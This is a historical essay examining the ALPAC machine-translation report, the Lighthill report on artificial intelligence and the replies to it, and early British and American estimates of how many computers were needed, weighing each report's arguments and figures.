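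The formula is sound, but the result depends heavily on the reading times. The doubled reading time came from Carroll's experiment, in which people timed themselves reading and rating each sentence. Orr and Small had found that readers of raw output were only 21% slower. If that means 21% more time, each reader lost about 17 cents and the break-even point rises to 83 readers. Human translation is still cheaper for a document with 175 readers, but raw output is cheaper for many more documents than the committee thought.

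The number of readers is even more doubtful. ALPAC counted every copy as a reader, although it worried elsewhere that agencies were producing translations nobody read. Its imaginary agency also reached 11 million words a year only because each of the 50 analysts read a different text. If each text had one reader, raw output would have saved the agency about $145,000 a year. The committee had not measured readership, but it assumed that 90% of the texts had 175 readers each and arrived at a loss of roughly $1.25 million.

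Other choices favoured the machine. The formula includes the time readers lost but not the consequences of their misunderstandings, which could be serious in intelligence work. The committee also thought that raw machine output should be compared with a quick, uncorrected dictated translation, which would probably have cost less than the Service's finished product. It used the Service's price because it had no figures for dictation.

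Paying someone to type the Russian text into the computer accounted for $4.09 of the machine's $7.63 cost. But by the same formula, even if the machine had cost nothing, the break-even point would have risen only to 27 readers, using the committee's reading times. Better output would have helped far more, because it would have reduced the loss for every reader.

ALPAC insisted on using current costs, which is the right rule for a buyer. For the longer term, it quoted Victor Yngve, who led research on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but thought no one could predict how soon researchers would acquire the basic knowledge it required. The committee had no way to include this view of the technology's prospects in its calculations.

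### What ALPAC recommended

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It thought research should continue for the sake of science, but that foreseeable improvements in practical translation were not a sensible reason for it. It added that it might have taken a different view if it had found a pressing need for machine translation.

The committee recommended spending on practical translation and on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. For translation, it wanted better ways to measure quality, faster human translation, studies of delay, and machine aids. It declined to name a sum and advised against spending extravagantly on a small business that was already doing its job. It wanted agencies to support computational linguistics as science, regardless of any contribution it might make to translation. The members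 had set aside the scientific case for support in the preface, but they returned to it here to justify funding computational linguistics.

ALPAC had good reason to value the science. A decade earlier, most linguists had believed that ordinary sentences were grammatically unambiguous. Computer programs that grew partly out of work on translation showed that this was wrong by listing every possible analysis of a sentence. ALPAC called the effect on linguistics by far the most important outcome of the translation work.

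The academy asked Pierce for a separate statement because of a concern, recorded by Harvey Brooks, that readers would take the report as a case against the whole field. Pierce argued that small experiments with language had been seriously deceptive and that useful research had to be large. He proposed giving four or five centres $600,000 to $700,000 a year each for linguistics, or $2.5 million to $3 million altogether. This was more than the government had been spending on machine translation and related subjects, which ALPAC estimated at about $2 million a year. Brooks passed the statement on with the caution that his committee had not weighed it against the National Science Foundation's other programmes.

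Pierce listed several possible benefits, including better language teaching, special languages for pilots and control towers, and help with searching for information. Neither he nor ALPAC estimated the value of any of them, although the committee had counted the translators, pages and dollars involved in translation. A budget officer would therefore have found far more to work with in the discouraging findings on translation than in the list of benefits.

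### Criticisms of the report

Hutchins mainly criticises ALPAC for considering only the needs of the US government and military for Russian documents and ignoring other languages and users, especially in commerce and industry. He is largely right. The committee knew of a good counterexample, the European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, which had to translate into and out of four official languages. ALPAC described the Community's computer-made glossaries with approval, but it did not ask whether an organisation with that much routine translation might also find a use for rougher machine output.

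Hutchins also objects to the committee's comparison of four recent systems with the 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM. Two of the four were still experimental, which ALPAC did not mention, and all four had to translate an ordinary article for which nobody had updated their dictionaries. The 1954 system had translated only a restricted set of sentences it was designed for. The comparison would be unfair as a measure of ten years' progress, but the committee told readers that the 1954 sentences were simple or selected, and it used them mainly to show how misleading a demonstration can be. Its failure to say that two of the recent systems were experimental is the more serious fault.

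The third criticism is that ALPAC overstated the spending. It wrote that the government had spent some $20 million in ten years on machine translation and closely related subjects. Hutchins points out that this total includes about $100,000 for a British group, the cost of the committee itself, and nearly $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not consider directly related. It also includes $11.9 million from the armed services with no list of recipients, and he thinks as much as two-thirds of the Air Force's share may have gone on computer equipment. He estimates the total at $12 million to $13 million.

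The committee remarked that the $20 million was more than the government spent on translation in a year. On Hutchins's estimate, the two sums are about equal. But it is odd to compare ten years of research with one year of translation. If translation had cost $13 million in each of those years, even the higher research figure of $20 million would be only about 15% of the ten-year spending on translation. Hutchins nevertheless agrees with ALPAC that the return on the research money was poor.

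### The case for the report

The simplest defence of the ALPAC report is that three agencies, which were funding the research mostly for practical reasons, asked for advice and received a careful answer. Machine output still needed editing before the agencies could use it, and editing removed most of the savings. Hutchins accepts that the committee was right to be sceptical, to favour aids for translators and to call for more basic research.

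*Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing* (Church and Rau, 1995) treated the early boom in machine translation as an example of the danger of excessive optimism. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), the computational linguist Kenneth Church argues that Pierce's objections deserve more attention than modern textbooks give them. He describes Pierce as a supporter of both science and engineering who wanted science judged by peer review and applications judged by a business case. On this reading, Pierce was objecting to research that its supporters had justified by practical benefits it could not yet deliver.

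Church calls Pierce an outspoken critic of AI who objected to any attempt to come close to human intelligence, including machine translation. His opposition might make a reader more cautious about the committee's judgements of what was likely, but it has little bearing on Carroll's ratings or the number of unemployed translators.

Church considers the charge that the report was too American relatively minor. If the technology was no good and overpriced for Americans, he asks, for whom would it have been appropriate? This challenge is fair, and it is strongest on quality, since readers anywhere would have trouble with garbled sentences. It is weaker on price, because the committee's calculation depended on a bureau with thousands of spare translators who worked cheaply at home. A country with fewer translators would have had a higher *C*ₕ, and readers with simpler documents might have had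 a lower *T*ₘ. By 1966 the Georgetown system was also operating at the European atomic energy laboratory at Ispra in Italy. ALPAC printed a sample of its output but did not describe how people there used it.

### Japan's reply

The fullest foreign response to the report was *A Japanese View of Machine Translation* (1989), in which the Japan Electronic Industry Development Association (JEIDA) went through it topic by topic. JEIDA agreed with much of the report, including the need for basic theory and better ways to evaluate translations. It objected that the committee's view of English as the language of science was mainly American, and that the committee had almost entirely neglected how people might use machine translation.

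Japanese customers wanted different things translated. About 80% of the documents in JEIDA's survey concerned international activities such as trade, and many were manuals and product catalogues. Their readers often accepted a plain sentence-by-sentence translation as long as the technical terms were consistent, which was what the machines did best. Nearly half of all translation was from Japanese into English, so much of the demand came from organisations that wanted foreigners to read their documents. ALPAC's cost comparison left out this kind of customer, since it covered only an agency that wanted to read foreign documents.

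Price had also begun to matter in a way ALPAC had not investigated. A human translation from English into Japanese cost about ¥2,550 a page, and a rough machine translation cost ¥180. Post-editing raised the machine translation's price to ¥2,100, which removed most of the saving, much as it had in 1965. Some users went without post-editing, reading the rough version for an outline and checking it against the source when accuracy mattered. JEIDA expected this use to grow, and latent demand to become actual demand once translation systems were established.

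JEIDA's figures need some caution, partly because it represented an industry with a stake in the answer. It named 17 companies in Japan that were developing translation systems. Makers had sold more than 4,000 systems, but customers had reportedly returned many and left others idle. JEIDA's estimate of an ¥800 billion translation market rests on 119 usable replies from 1,874 companies. It also put the volume at 18 to 23 billion pages a year, which at its own prices would have cost more than 50 times its market estimate. Japanese interest was real, however. In 1992 JTEC, an American centre that assessed Japanese technology, found that Japan regarded machine translation as an important strategic technology, both for absorbing foreign information and for sending its own abroad.

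Japanese evidence from 1989 can't show that raw output would have been worth buying in 1966, because the machines had improved since then. JEIDA recognised this and made its main criticism conditional. It wrote that if ALPAC had meant to judge the future, ALPAC was mistaken about both the growth of demand and the progress of the technology. ALPAC had made only a brief forecast about the technology, that a sudden or quick success was very unlikely. It made no forecast about demand, although its case against practical research relied on demand staying small.

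## How a division into categories decided the verdict on artificial intelligence (Lighthill, 1973)

In 1966, the year ALPAC reported, Edinburgh University appointed Donald Michie to direct its Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, which the Science Research Council helped to fund. By the early 1970s, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), the council was concerned that British AI research wasn't delivering what its supporters had promised.

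The council also faced requests for a lot more money. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, both wanted a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most American AI researchers used. A British group that owned one could have run American programs immediately. The British Library catalogue of Michie's papers lists an annexe on phased funding, which belonged to a proposal to the council for a seven-year project.

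### The commission

The council already had advice from a panel of computer professionals, which had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence in a wider review of computing science. In *Comments on Martin Lam's article* (1990), Michie, the Edinburgh director, recalled that the council had endorsed and published this review. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, read a draft of the review and then commissioned James Lighthill on a personal basis. According to Michie, Lighthill's report was never formally referred to the council. Michie was hardly a neutral witness, but Lighthill also wrote that the commission came from the chairman.

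Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluids, and had no background in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the survey that opens the published volume, Lighthill (1972) explains that Flowers wanted an outsider with experience of cross-disciplinary research. Lighthill offered his lay view to prepare council members for reading the specialists' reports. As he described it, the brief was modest and specified no particular need or standard by which to judge the field.

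Lighthill also had some less formal guidance. The historian Jon Agar went through his correspondence and concludes in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council gave this apparently independent report "a preliminary steer". Bushell, who draws on Agar's work, calls it quite a strong one. This makes the report less useful as an independent check on the council's opinion, but it doesn't show that Flowers dictated the conclusions, and Lighthill's arguments fit views he had held for many years.

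Agar found that Lighthill charged for 39 whole days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40. That is just under eight working weeks, which fits the two months he said he had spent.

Lighthill's report names about 50 people whose publications, letters or comments had helped him. In his printed reply, Michie objected that Lighthill had read the leading Americans, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, but had not asked for their opinions. This was a serious gap because the American effort was at least 20 times the size of the British one. In 1990 Michie said that Lighthill had asked to see the Edinburgh robot, Freddy, but had not wanted anyone to operate it or the project leaders to explain it. Michie's 1973 reply implies that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work at all, but on either account he did not watch the robot working.

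The published version of Lighthill's report leaves out all his specific comments on British research. The council had to decide whether to pay for particular projects and machines in Britain, but the published text mostly covers the state of AI worldwide and its prospects for the next 25 years.

### The three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term motive. Category A, advanced automation, was work meant to replace people with machines for specific purposes, such as recognising speech, translating, assembling products or proving theorems. He thought it should meet the same criteria as other automation, so he compared it with conventional engineering, such as a British automatic landing system for aircraft that used classical control methods. The regulator had certified that system after requiring a failure rate of less than one in ten million.

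Category C covered computer-based studies of the central nervous system, which modeled brains and minds. A researcher might simulate part of the visual cortex, or the way people understand sentences, and compare the model with experimental data. Lighthill considered this work worthwhile for its own sake, provided that the researchers mastered the data.

Lighthill saw only a minor overlap between automation (A) and brain modelling (C). Both included pattern recognition and learning, but a useful machine does not have to recognise a pattern the way a brain does. Automation had more in common with control engineering, and brain modelling with psychology and neurobiology. If AI had consisted only of A and C, he wrote, there would have been good reason to fund and organise them separately.

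The case for AI as a single field depended on Lighthill's category B, where the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill defined a robot as an automatic device that mimics some human functions but is not meant to replace people in any useful activity. This definition excludes an industrial robot on an assembly line but includes a chess program, which has no body.

His argument went as follows:

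1. A and C have clear aims, but the aims are different.
2. Only B could join them into one field.
3. The main justification for B is what it can supply to A and C.
4. Progress in B has been even more disappointing than in A and C.
5. The bridge is therefore failing, and over the next 25 years AI will split up and its parts will join neighbouring fields.

Only the claim about disappointing progress is a finding about research results. The claims that B was meant to join A to C, and that this was its main justification, come from how Lighthill drew the categories. Martin Lam, a former civil servant, noted in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) how "elegantly and conveniently" the classification fitted the conclusions. He was not looking for reasons to dismiss the report, since he thought Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong.

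### Research on general methods

Suppose a researcher in 1972 wanted to know how a machine could search a large number of possible solutions without trying them all. She had no industrial task in mind and did not care whether people searched the same way. Lighthill's scheme would put her project in category A if she took her problems from a practical field, and in B if she tested her ideas on chess or toy blocks. A reviewer would then ask whether a project in A did better than conventional engineering, or what a project in B had contributed to A and C, but not what she had learned about search.

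Lighthill did discuss work of this kind, and in both categories he found that programs succeeded when they contained a great deal of detailed knowledge about one type of problem, while programs meant to be general disappointed. This is his best argument for splitting up the field. If every success depends on special knowledge, researchers should work closely with the people who have it, and there may be little left for a general science of intelligence.

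However, the way he assigned results to categories made B look less productive than it was.

| Work | Where Lighthill discussed it | His assessment |
|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL, which inferred chemical structures from instrument readings | A | Relatively good success, thanks to detailed chemical knowledge |
| Machine translation | A | The most notorious disappointment |
| Theorem proving by formal logic | A | Defeated by the number of combinations |
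| New programming languages | A, with some credit to B | Invaluable in many kinds of programming |
| Models of visual memory | C | Some of the best work, done by experimental psychologists |
| Machines with cameras and arms | B | Gravely disappointing |
| Chess programs | B | Experienced amateur standard |
| General problem-solving programs | B | Always disappointing on actual problems |
| Terry Winograd's language program | B | Remarkable, but mainly a contribution to C |

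The programming languages included list-processing languages, which spared programmers from working out their storage needs in advance. AI researchers had developed them, and other programmers found them useful. Lighthill described this as a spin-off and pointed out that ordinary computing laboratories had also produced excellent languages.

Winograd's program, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held typed conversations about simulated blocks on a table. It carried out commands to stack them, asked for clarification when a command was ambiguous, and answered questions about what it had done. Some researchers told Lighthill that it had restored their confidence in AI as a single field. He devoted a postscript to the program and praised it highly, but concluded that its biggest influence was on the psychology of language, which belonged to his category C. He also cautioned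 against generalizing from a single success.

Lighthill's standard for B was that it should supply A and C with useful ideas. The languages and Winograd's program had done this, so they were evidence that B was at least partly working as a bridge. He could reasonably have said that this was too little for 25 years of work, but he didn't estimate how much would have been enough.

### The combinatorial explosion

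Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments. He thought researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the size of the problem.

If a program has *n* choices at each step and has to find a sequence of *r* steps, there are *n*ʳ possible sequences. With 10 choices and 12 steps, that is 10¹², or a trillion. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need nearly 12 days to check them all. In the same time, a computer 1,000 times faster could check every sequence of only 15 steps. Giving the program more knowledge can lengthen the search, because each new fact may suggest new things to try. If the number of choices rises from 10 to 20, the original computer would need about 130 years to check every 12-step sequence.

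Programmers dealt with this by using heuristics, rules for deciding where to look first or what to ignore. If a rule keeps only the two most promising of 10 choices at each of 12 steps, the program has 4,096 sequences to check and finishes almost at once. But if only one sequence is correct, and the rule has a 5% chance of discarding it at each step, the program will miss it 46% of the time.

Lighthill aimed the argument mainly at programs that tried to prove theorems from the rules of logic and programs meant to solve problems of any kind. He also used it against machines that learned to recognise spoken words, which he thought could work only with a tiny vocabulary such as the ten digits. For the same reason, he expected that no one would be able to extend Winograd's methods to a much wider subject than blocks on a table.

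Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he regarded their success as a setback for the more ambitious versions of AI, because people had to supply the knowledge in them. In a chess program, for example, human players worked out how to score a position, and the computer contributed speed and reliability. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who wrote the main reply in the volume, thought this objection was irrelevant, because learning how to express human knowledge so that a machine could use it was one of the aims of the research.

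Sutherland also argued that nobody could yet know how far good heuristics would overcome the combinatorial explosion, and he called Lighthill's doubts "almost an act of faith". He was right that the arithmetic proves less than Lighthill suggested, because it rules out blind search for large problems but doesn't limit how good heuristics can become.

The combinatorial explosion also occurred in theorem proving, speech recognition, puzzles and language. Lighthill took this as a reason against studying it in general, because the only remedies he had seen were specific to one kind of problem. But an obstacle that appears in so many applications would seem to be a good reason for general study. Sutherland agreed that individual heuristics had limited generality, but thought that the methods for combining and applying them were general. Much of the disagreement about category B is over whether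 those methods are general.

### The replies printed with the report

The council published Lighthill's survey with four replies. The contributors disagreed most about whether category B had a subject of its own. Sutherland thought it did, and proposed that B stand for "basic" research into the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour.

He explained how basic AI research differed from both A and C. An engineer who wants to land an aircraft automatically needs a moderately complicated system that guides it down a beam, but the system doesn't have to be intelligent. This is the right choice for category A, but it teaches little about intelligence. A psychologist in category C has to reproduce human limitations, such as holding only about seven items in short-term memory. A researcher in basic AI can ignore both the engineer's costs and the psychologist's data.

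Sutherland also gave a scientific reason for building real robots. When people describe a scene to a computer, they have already done much of the work of interpreting it. A camera picture contains stray lines that are not the edges of anything, and it leaves out some real edges. Researchers had found that a program needs to know which solid shapes are plausible so that it can look again for a missing edge. They had not appreciated how hard this was until they tried to make machines use raw pictures.

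Michie thought Lighthill had mistaken the equipment for the science. He wrote that researchers used robots to test theories, much as aircraft engineers used wind tunnels, and that the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight was aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. The analogy suited Lighthill, who was an expert on fluids. But Michie admitted that the corresponding science for AI was still primitive. He listed results on search, recognition and learning, including theorems about heuristic search, but a sceptical funder could still have doubted that they would lead to a science comparable to aerodynamics.

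Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory basically agreed with Lighthill. He rejected the argument that AI's side effects justified it, because several of the ideas Sutherland credited to AI were older or came from elsewhere. One was that a program cannot finish analysing the grammar of a sentence before it starts on the meaning. Needham had first met this idea 16 years earlier, and it was not new then. He thought AI researchers had done excellent work packaging such techniques in programming languages, but had not invented them all.

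Needham saw that the case for category B would be stronger if there were general principles for using heuristics. He cited a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael as one example, but said he did not expect to find many more. He also warned the council against dismissing AI altogether, since that would penalise sound projects along with weak ones. He thought "artificial intelligence" covered activities too varied for the council to have a single policy on it, favourable or unfavourable.

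Bushell puts the fourth respondent, Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh, firmly on Lighthill's side, which is mostly right. Longuet-Higgins praised the critique of AI's technological ambitions and thought AI's main scientific value was what it could reveal about human thought. He complained only that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software, and he suggested the name "cognitive science" for the disciplines involved. But he also sympathized with Sutherland's redefinition of category B, because he thought some general problems recurred in many areas of cognitive science.

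Sutherland's reply defended AI most fully, but he was cautious about how Britain should fund it. He thought that Britain had little first-class basic work and that much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised against spending a sum like £1 million at once. Instead, he wanted the council to send good young researchers to the United States, generously support any outstanding individual it could find, and make a PDP-10 available. Michie thought this low opinion of British research deserved a strong challenge, but he left that to outside observers because he had founded the oldest British group. He also said that a PDP-10 was essential for significant work over the next few years.

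### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had developed the list-processing language LISP, attacked the categories most directly. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he wrote that they had no place for what was, or should have been, the field's main scientific activity. He described this as studying the structure of information and of problem solving, independently of applications and of how animals or people do it.

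His reason was that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer. If so, researchers can learn about looking ahead from a chess program without claiming that the program is useful or resembles a brain.

McCarthy supported this by correcting Lighthill's account of chess programs. Lighthill had attributed a program's skill to the function that scored positions, as the first programmers had, but experiments showed that choosing which moves to examine mattered even more. Programs usually went wrong because they had never looked at the right line of play, and newer ones often had simpler scoring functions. McCarthy also misread Lighthill, thinking that he had put chess in category A when he had discussed it at length under B.

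McCarthy also questioned the comparison with automatic landing. The conventional system followed radio signals to a straight, cleared runway. He thought AI would become necessary for landing on an unprepared dirt strip, where the machine would have to tell the strip from a road and there might be cows in the way. This is a fair criticism of how Lighthill tested category A, because a reviewer who compares AI with conventional methods only on jobs those methods already do well will not find out what AI might add.

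McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised the problem of combinatorial explosion from the beginning and usually used heuristics to reduce it. He conceded that some of them had briefly been too optimistic about general methods for proving theorems.

McCarthy conceded that most of AI's significant contributions to practical computing were peripheral to its central ideas. He also conceded that its contributions to the study of the brain had been small and mostly negative, showing that certain proposed mechanisms would not work. He complained that researchers often made a computer do something new without explaining how the program worked, and that some had oversold their general schemes. Overall, he thought AI had been "only moderately successful". He and Lighthill therefore held similar views on what AI had so far done for automation and brain science, but disagreed about whether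 those contributions were the right way to judge it.

*Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, in a draft for McCarthy (1990), still called Lighthill's division of the field "eccentric". But Agar found that Michie had drawn a similar map in a 1964 report to the council on the state of computing science. It was shaped like a dumbbell, with advanced computer science and automation at one end, computer-based brain research at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two maps are so similar that Lighthill must have based his on Michie's, directly or indirectly.

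Michie had placed machine intelligence inside the computing end, near the bridge, so a reader who doubted the bridge could still recognise machine intelligence as a subject. The important difference in Lighthill's scheme was that it put experimental programs with no obvious application on the bridge itself, category B. In 1990 Michie accepted that the three categories were useful and objected only to using them to partition AI. He would have called B the whole of AI, with some of its work leaning towards automation and some towards the study of the mind.

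### How far robots were the test

Lighthill surveyed more than a dozen applications and saw definite promise in categories A and C, so it is not quite accurate to say that he looked at robots and condemned AI. Even his discussion of B gives only a small part of its space to machines with cameras and arms, and more to chess and Winograd's program. He used robot building as the test for one conclusion, that AI was not a coherent field, and he could do so only because he used "robot" to cover almost any program without a practical or biological purpose.

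This conclusion resulted more from Lighthill's categories than from the robots. Lighthill wrote that he was judging category B by its own rules and aims, but the researchers who replied to him did not recognise the aims he gave it. He named one result that would have impressed him, a general-purpose program that could solve problems over a wide field, but found it "as remote as ever". This was a very demanding test, because researchers had to reach their most distant goal before they got much credit for progress towards it.

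In 1972, scientists whom Lighthill considered able and respected wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check such predictions against the record of earlier ones. Sutherland replied that wild forecasts had no bearing on the merit of what researchers had achieved. Lighthill's check was a sensible way to decide how far to trust the new forecasts, but Sutherland was right that it could not measure the value of existing work.

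Lighthill's evidence was also thin for such a broad conclusion. He made no measurements and cited very few specific publications, mainly Winograd's thesis. ALPAC's figures are detailed enough to recalculate, but readers of Lighthill mostly have to accept or reject his impression of the literature.

Lighthill could have kept A and C and defined B as the study of general methods. The natural test would then have been whether a method developed for one kind of problem also worked on others. This would have given proper credit to B's programming languages and its findings about search. The verdict might still have been unfavourable, because Needham asked roughly this question and thought there was little to find.

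### What research is for

Agar argues that the dispute was really about the purpose of research. Throughout his career, Lighthill held that the best research was closely tied to solving practical problems. He had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. According to an obituary that Agar cites, Lighthill delayed his founding paper on aerodynamic noise by 16 months to rewrite it for the designers of aircraft engines. When he returned to the subject of AI in 1982, he complained that others wanted the field "to dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry.

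This explains why Lighthill was comfortable with automation and suspicious of chess. It explains his approval of category C less well, because he valued that work as knowledge for its own sake. But work in both A and C has an outside check. A factory can find out whether a machine works, and an experimenter can find out whether a model fits the brain. Researchers who worked with toy blocks chose their own problem, and could have chosen one that happened to suit their methods.

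Sutherland and Michie saw this freedom as an advantage. Sutherland thought that researchers in basic AI should pick the problems that would teach them most, free of the pressure to produce something useful, which kept engineers from thinking about general questions. Michie wanted funders to let researchers choose their own problems and to judge the work by whether it advanced computer programming. This standard would have been a kind of outside check, but Lighthill had already classed such advances as spin-off.

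Edinburgh's research was also closer to practical use than Lighthill's picture of category B suggests. Agar notes that Michie had helped to launch a university-based company to sell software for POP-2, a programming language his department had developed for AI, and asks whether Lighthill knew about this or set it aside. In December 1973 another correspondent offered a planned American vehicle for exploring Mars as a practical example of category B. But Lighthill had already put machines for exploring hostile environments in category A, so under his scheme a robot with a practical use no longer counted as category B.

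## How the need for computers was estimated from existing calculations

The officials who first considered how many electronic computers a country needed had almost no research to judge, whereas ALPAC and Lighthill each had at least ten years of it. In the spring of 1946 the public knew of one large electronic computer, the American ENIAC, and Britain was keeping its wartime codebreaking machines secret. Officials could see the calculating that people already did by hand and with desk machines, so they judged the need by that.

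### Dividing the work by the speed

Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, directed the National Physical Laboratory, a British government research centre near London. In a 1946 memorandum, printed in Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, he described how scientists got their calculations done. A mathematician wrote detailed instructions, a "computer" (which still meant a person) followed them, and a desk machine did the adding and multiplying. The electronic machine he wanted to build would do the work of both the person and the desk machine.

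Anyone who sees the new machine as a replacement for human computers can estimate the need for it by division:

*M* = *L* ÷ (*s* × *t*)

*M* is the number of machines needed, *L* is the hours of calculation that people do or have waiting each year, *s* is how many times faster a machine is than a person, and *t* is the hours each machine runs per year.

Suppose 2,000 people each calculate for 2,000 hours a year, so that *L* is 4 million hours. Darwin's staff expected their machine to multiply about 20,000 times as fast as an ordinary calculating machine. At that speed it would finish the year's work in 200 hours. Repairs and the preparation of problems would use up much of the gain, so suppose the real advantage is only 2,000. If the machine runs for 2,000 hours a year, then

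*M* = 4,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 2,000) = 1

The arithmetic is right, but *L* includes only the work that people thought worth doing at the old cost. If scientists ask for 50 times as much calculation once it is cheap, *M* is 50. If 200,000 clerks also do routine work that a machine could take over, their work adds 400 million hours, which would require another 100 machines. Clerical work involves a lot of reading and printing for each calculation, so the machine's advantage over a clerk might be 200 times instead of 2,000, and the clerks' work alone would need 1,000 machines.

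The formula also implies that fewer machines are needed as they get faster. Doubling a machine's speed halves *M*, but it also makes each calculation cheaper, which gives people a reason to request more calculations.

### One machine for Britain

The mathematician Alan Turing finished his design for the laboratory's machine, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), at the end of 1945. John Womersley, who ran the mathematics division, estimated its cost at £60,000 to £70,000. In March 1946 he told the laboratory's executive committee that the ACE would do more work than three large American calculating machines combined. He thought a copy would cost about a quarter as much as the original, but that nobody would need a second machine because the first would have so much capacity.

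The committee also heard reasons to expect more demand. The mathematical physicist Douglas Hartree said that the ACE would make it possible to tackle completely new ranges of problems. Another member hoped that the charges would not be high enough to discourage universities. The Ministry of Supply, which was responsible for weapons research, wrote that it wanted to calculate the paths of shells, bombs and rockets. Although the ACE had not yet been built, the ministry added that it might later consider having a similar machine made for itself.

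On 17 April 1946 Darwin, the laboratory's director, asked the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, which controlled the laboratory's larger spending, for money for the computer. In his memorandum, "Automatic Computing Engine (ACE)" (National Archives, DSIR 10/385), he thought it "very possible that the one machine would suffice" for all the problems the country would bring to it. This opinion helped his request, because the price was easier to justify if one machine could serve everyone.

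Darwin based his estimate that the country would need only one computer on the machine's speed and the ease of switching it between types of problem, not on a count of the waiting calculations. Easy switching lets users with different problems share a machine, which reduces the number needed if the amount of work is fixed. But it also makes the computer a general-purpose technology, which attracts work that nobody had thought of giving to it.

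An unclassified count of calculations would also have left out secret work. One section of Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, had run ten Colossus electronic computers around the clock. Womersley did not know about Colossus. A Colossus was much less flexible than the planned ACE, so the ten machines aren't evidence of demand for ten ACEs, but they show that one customer could keep several fast machines busy. Kenneth Flamm writes in *Military Roots* that codebreaking was the first use to justify large government spending on electronic computing machines.

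In May 1946 the department's advisory council agreed to recommend spending up to about £100,000 over three years if a first stage succeeded. The plan for a national machine then failed for practical reasons. Simon Lavington writes in *The ACE, the 'British National Computer'*, a chapter of his history of early British computers, that the Post Office, which was to build the machine, had too much telephone work to catch up on. Darwin next approached groups at Manchester and Cambridge, but they preferred to build their own computers, partly because the laboratory's contract looked restrictive. By 1947 the idea of a single national computer had been abandoned, although nobody had revised the estimate of need.

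The laboratory built a much smaller pilot version, which ran its first program in May 1950. English Electric, a manufacturer, developed it into a commercial computer, the DEUCE, and sold about 31 of the first two versions between 1955 and 1964. Customers used it for aircraft and reactor design, but also for financial analysis, tax tables, map making and choosing sites for power stations. According to the sales figures in *LEO and English Electric*, a later chapter of Lavington's history, another firm, Ferranti, sold 68 computers of the models it introduced between 1951 and 1959, and exported only 15 of them.

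These machines had less memory than Turing had planned for the ACE, so comparing their numbers directly with Darwin's estimate of one is slightly unfair. Demand also grew slowly at first. Ferranti sold only two of its first model, and Lavington dates the real rise in sales by the main British makers to the mid-1960s. Darwin's estimate was therefore reasonable for a laboratory deciding what to build in 1946, but it was a poor guide to how many computers the country would want ten years later.

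### Calculations, payrolls and bakeries

The government continued to describe the machine as a calculator. In May 1947 a member of Parliament, John Foster, asked whether Britain was building any giant electronic calculating machines, given the intricate calculations that modern planning required. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible, replied that officials, researchers and manufacturers would all be able to use the laboratory's machine "for calculations to which it may suitably be applied" (Hansard, 1947). Morrison named a broad range of users but only one kind of use, calculation. He may have been repeating the question's wording, so his answer is weak evidence of what the laboratory thought possible.

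J. Lyons & Co., a catering firm that ran bakeries and teashops, was already investigating a different use for computers. In February 1947 it wrote to Herman Goldstine, a computer pioneer at Princeton, about electronic calculators for offices. Two of its managers, Thompson and Standingford, visited him on 12 May, eleven days after Morrison's answer. Goldstine told Hartree about the visit, and Hartree invited the firm to Cambridge, where Maurice Wilkes's group was building a computer called EDSAC. In November the Lyons board gave the group £2,500 and lent it an employee for six months.

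Lyons decided to build its own version, which it named LEO, for Lyons Electronic Office. Like Darwin, the firm began with existing work, but it studied in detail how its offices did clerical work. It found that a fast calculator would be of limited use without equipment to feed in data and print results at a similar speed. This equipment was the most troublesome part of the project, and in 1953 Lyons abandoned the tape system that an outside company had spent years developing for it.

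LEO, the office computer of the catering firm Lyons, did its first real job in September 1951, for the firm's bakeries, and passed a full payroll trial in January 1953. The Ministry of Supply, which had wanted the ACE mainly for ballistics, approached Lyons about ballistic calculations, and in January 1952 Lyons received a contract to run them daily on LEO. Lyons set up a company to sell computers in 1954. That company and its successors sold about 13 of the next model and built about 100 of the one after that.

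By March 1955 the National Physical Laboratory had eight scientific staff working on clerical and industrial applications of computers. A minister told Parliament that they were studying large-scale accountancy and information processing, mathematical problems in industry, and the control of machine tools (Hansard, 1955). Only the mathematical problems would clearly have belonged in a 1946 count of scientific calculations.

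### Machines for the Census Bureau

American officials started from a wider range of work, largely because the Census Bureau was one of their first customers. According to the bureau's *UNIVAC I*, John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two main designers, discussed non-military uses with census officials while he was still working on that machine. In late 1945 and early 1946, he and his partner, Presper Eckert, talked to several agencies about building a new computer. The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, surveyed existing projects and asked George Stibitz, who had built early computers at Bell Laboratories, for advice.

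Stibitz did not think the agencies were ready to order a machine. Norberg, in *New Engineering Companies and the Evolution of The United States Computer Industry* (1993), reports that Stibitz recommended research and design first, then building and testing components, and only then constructing a computer. His advice concerned technical readiness, not how many computers the country would need. The bureau followed his plan and in June 1946 proposed a study contract for a machine suitable for both general mathematics and census reports.

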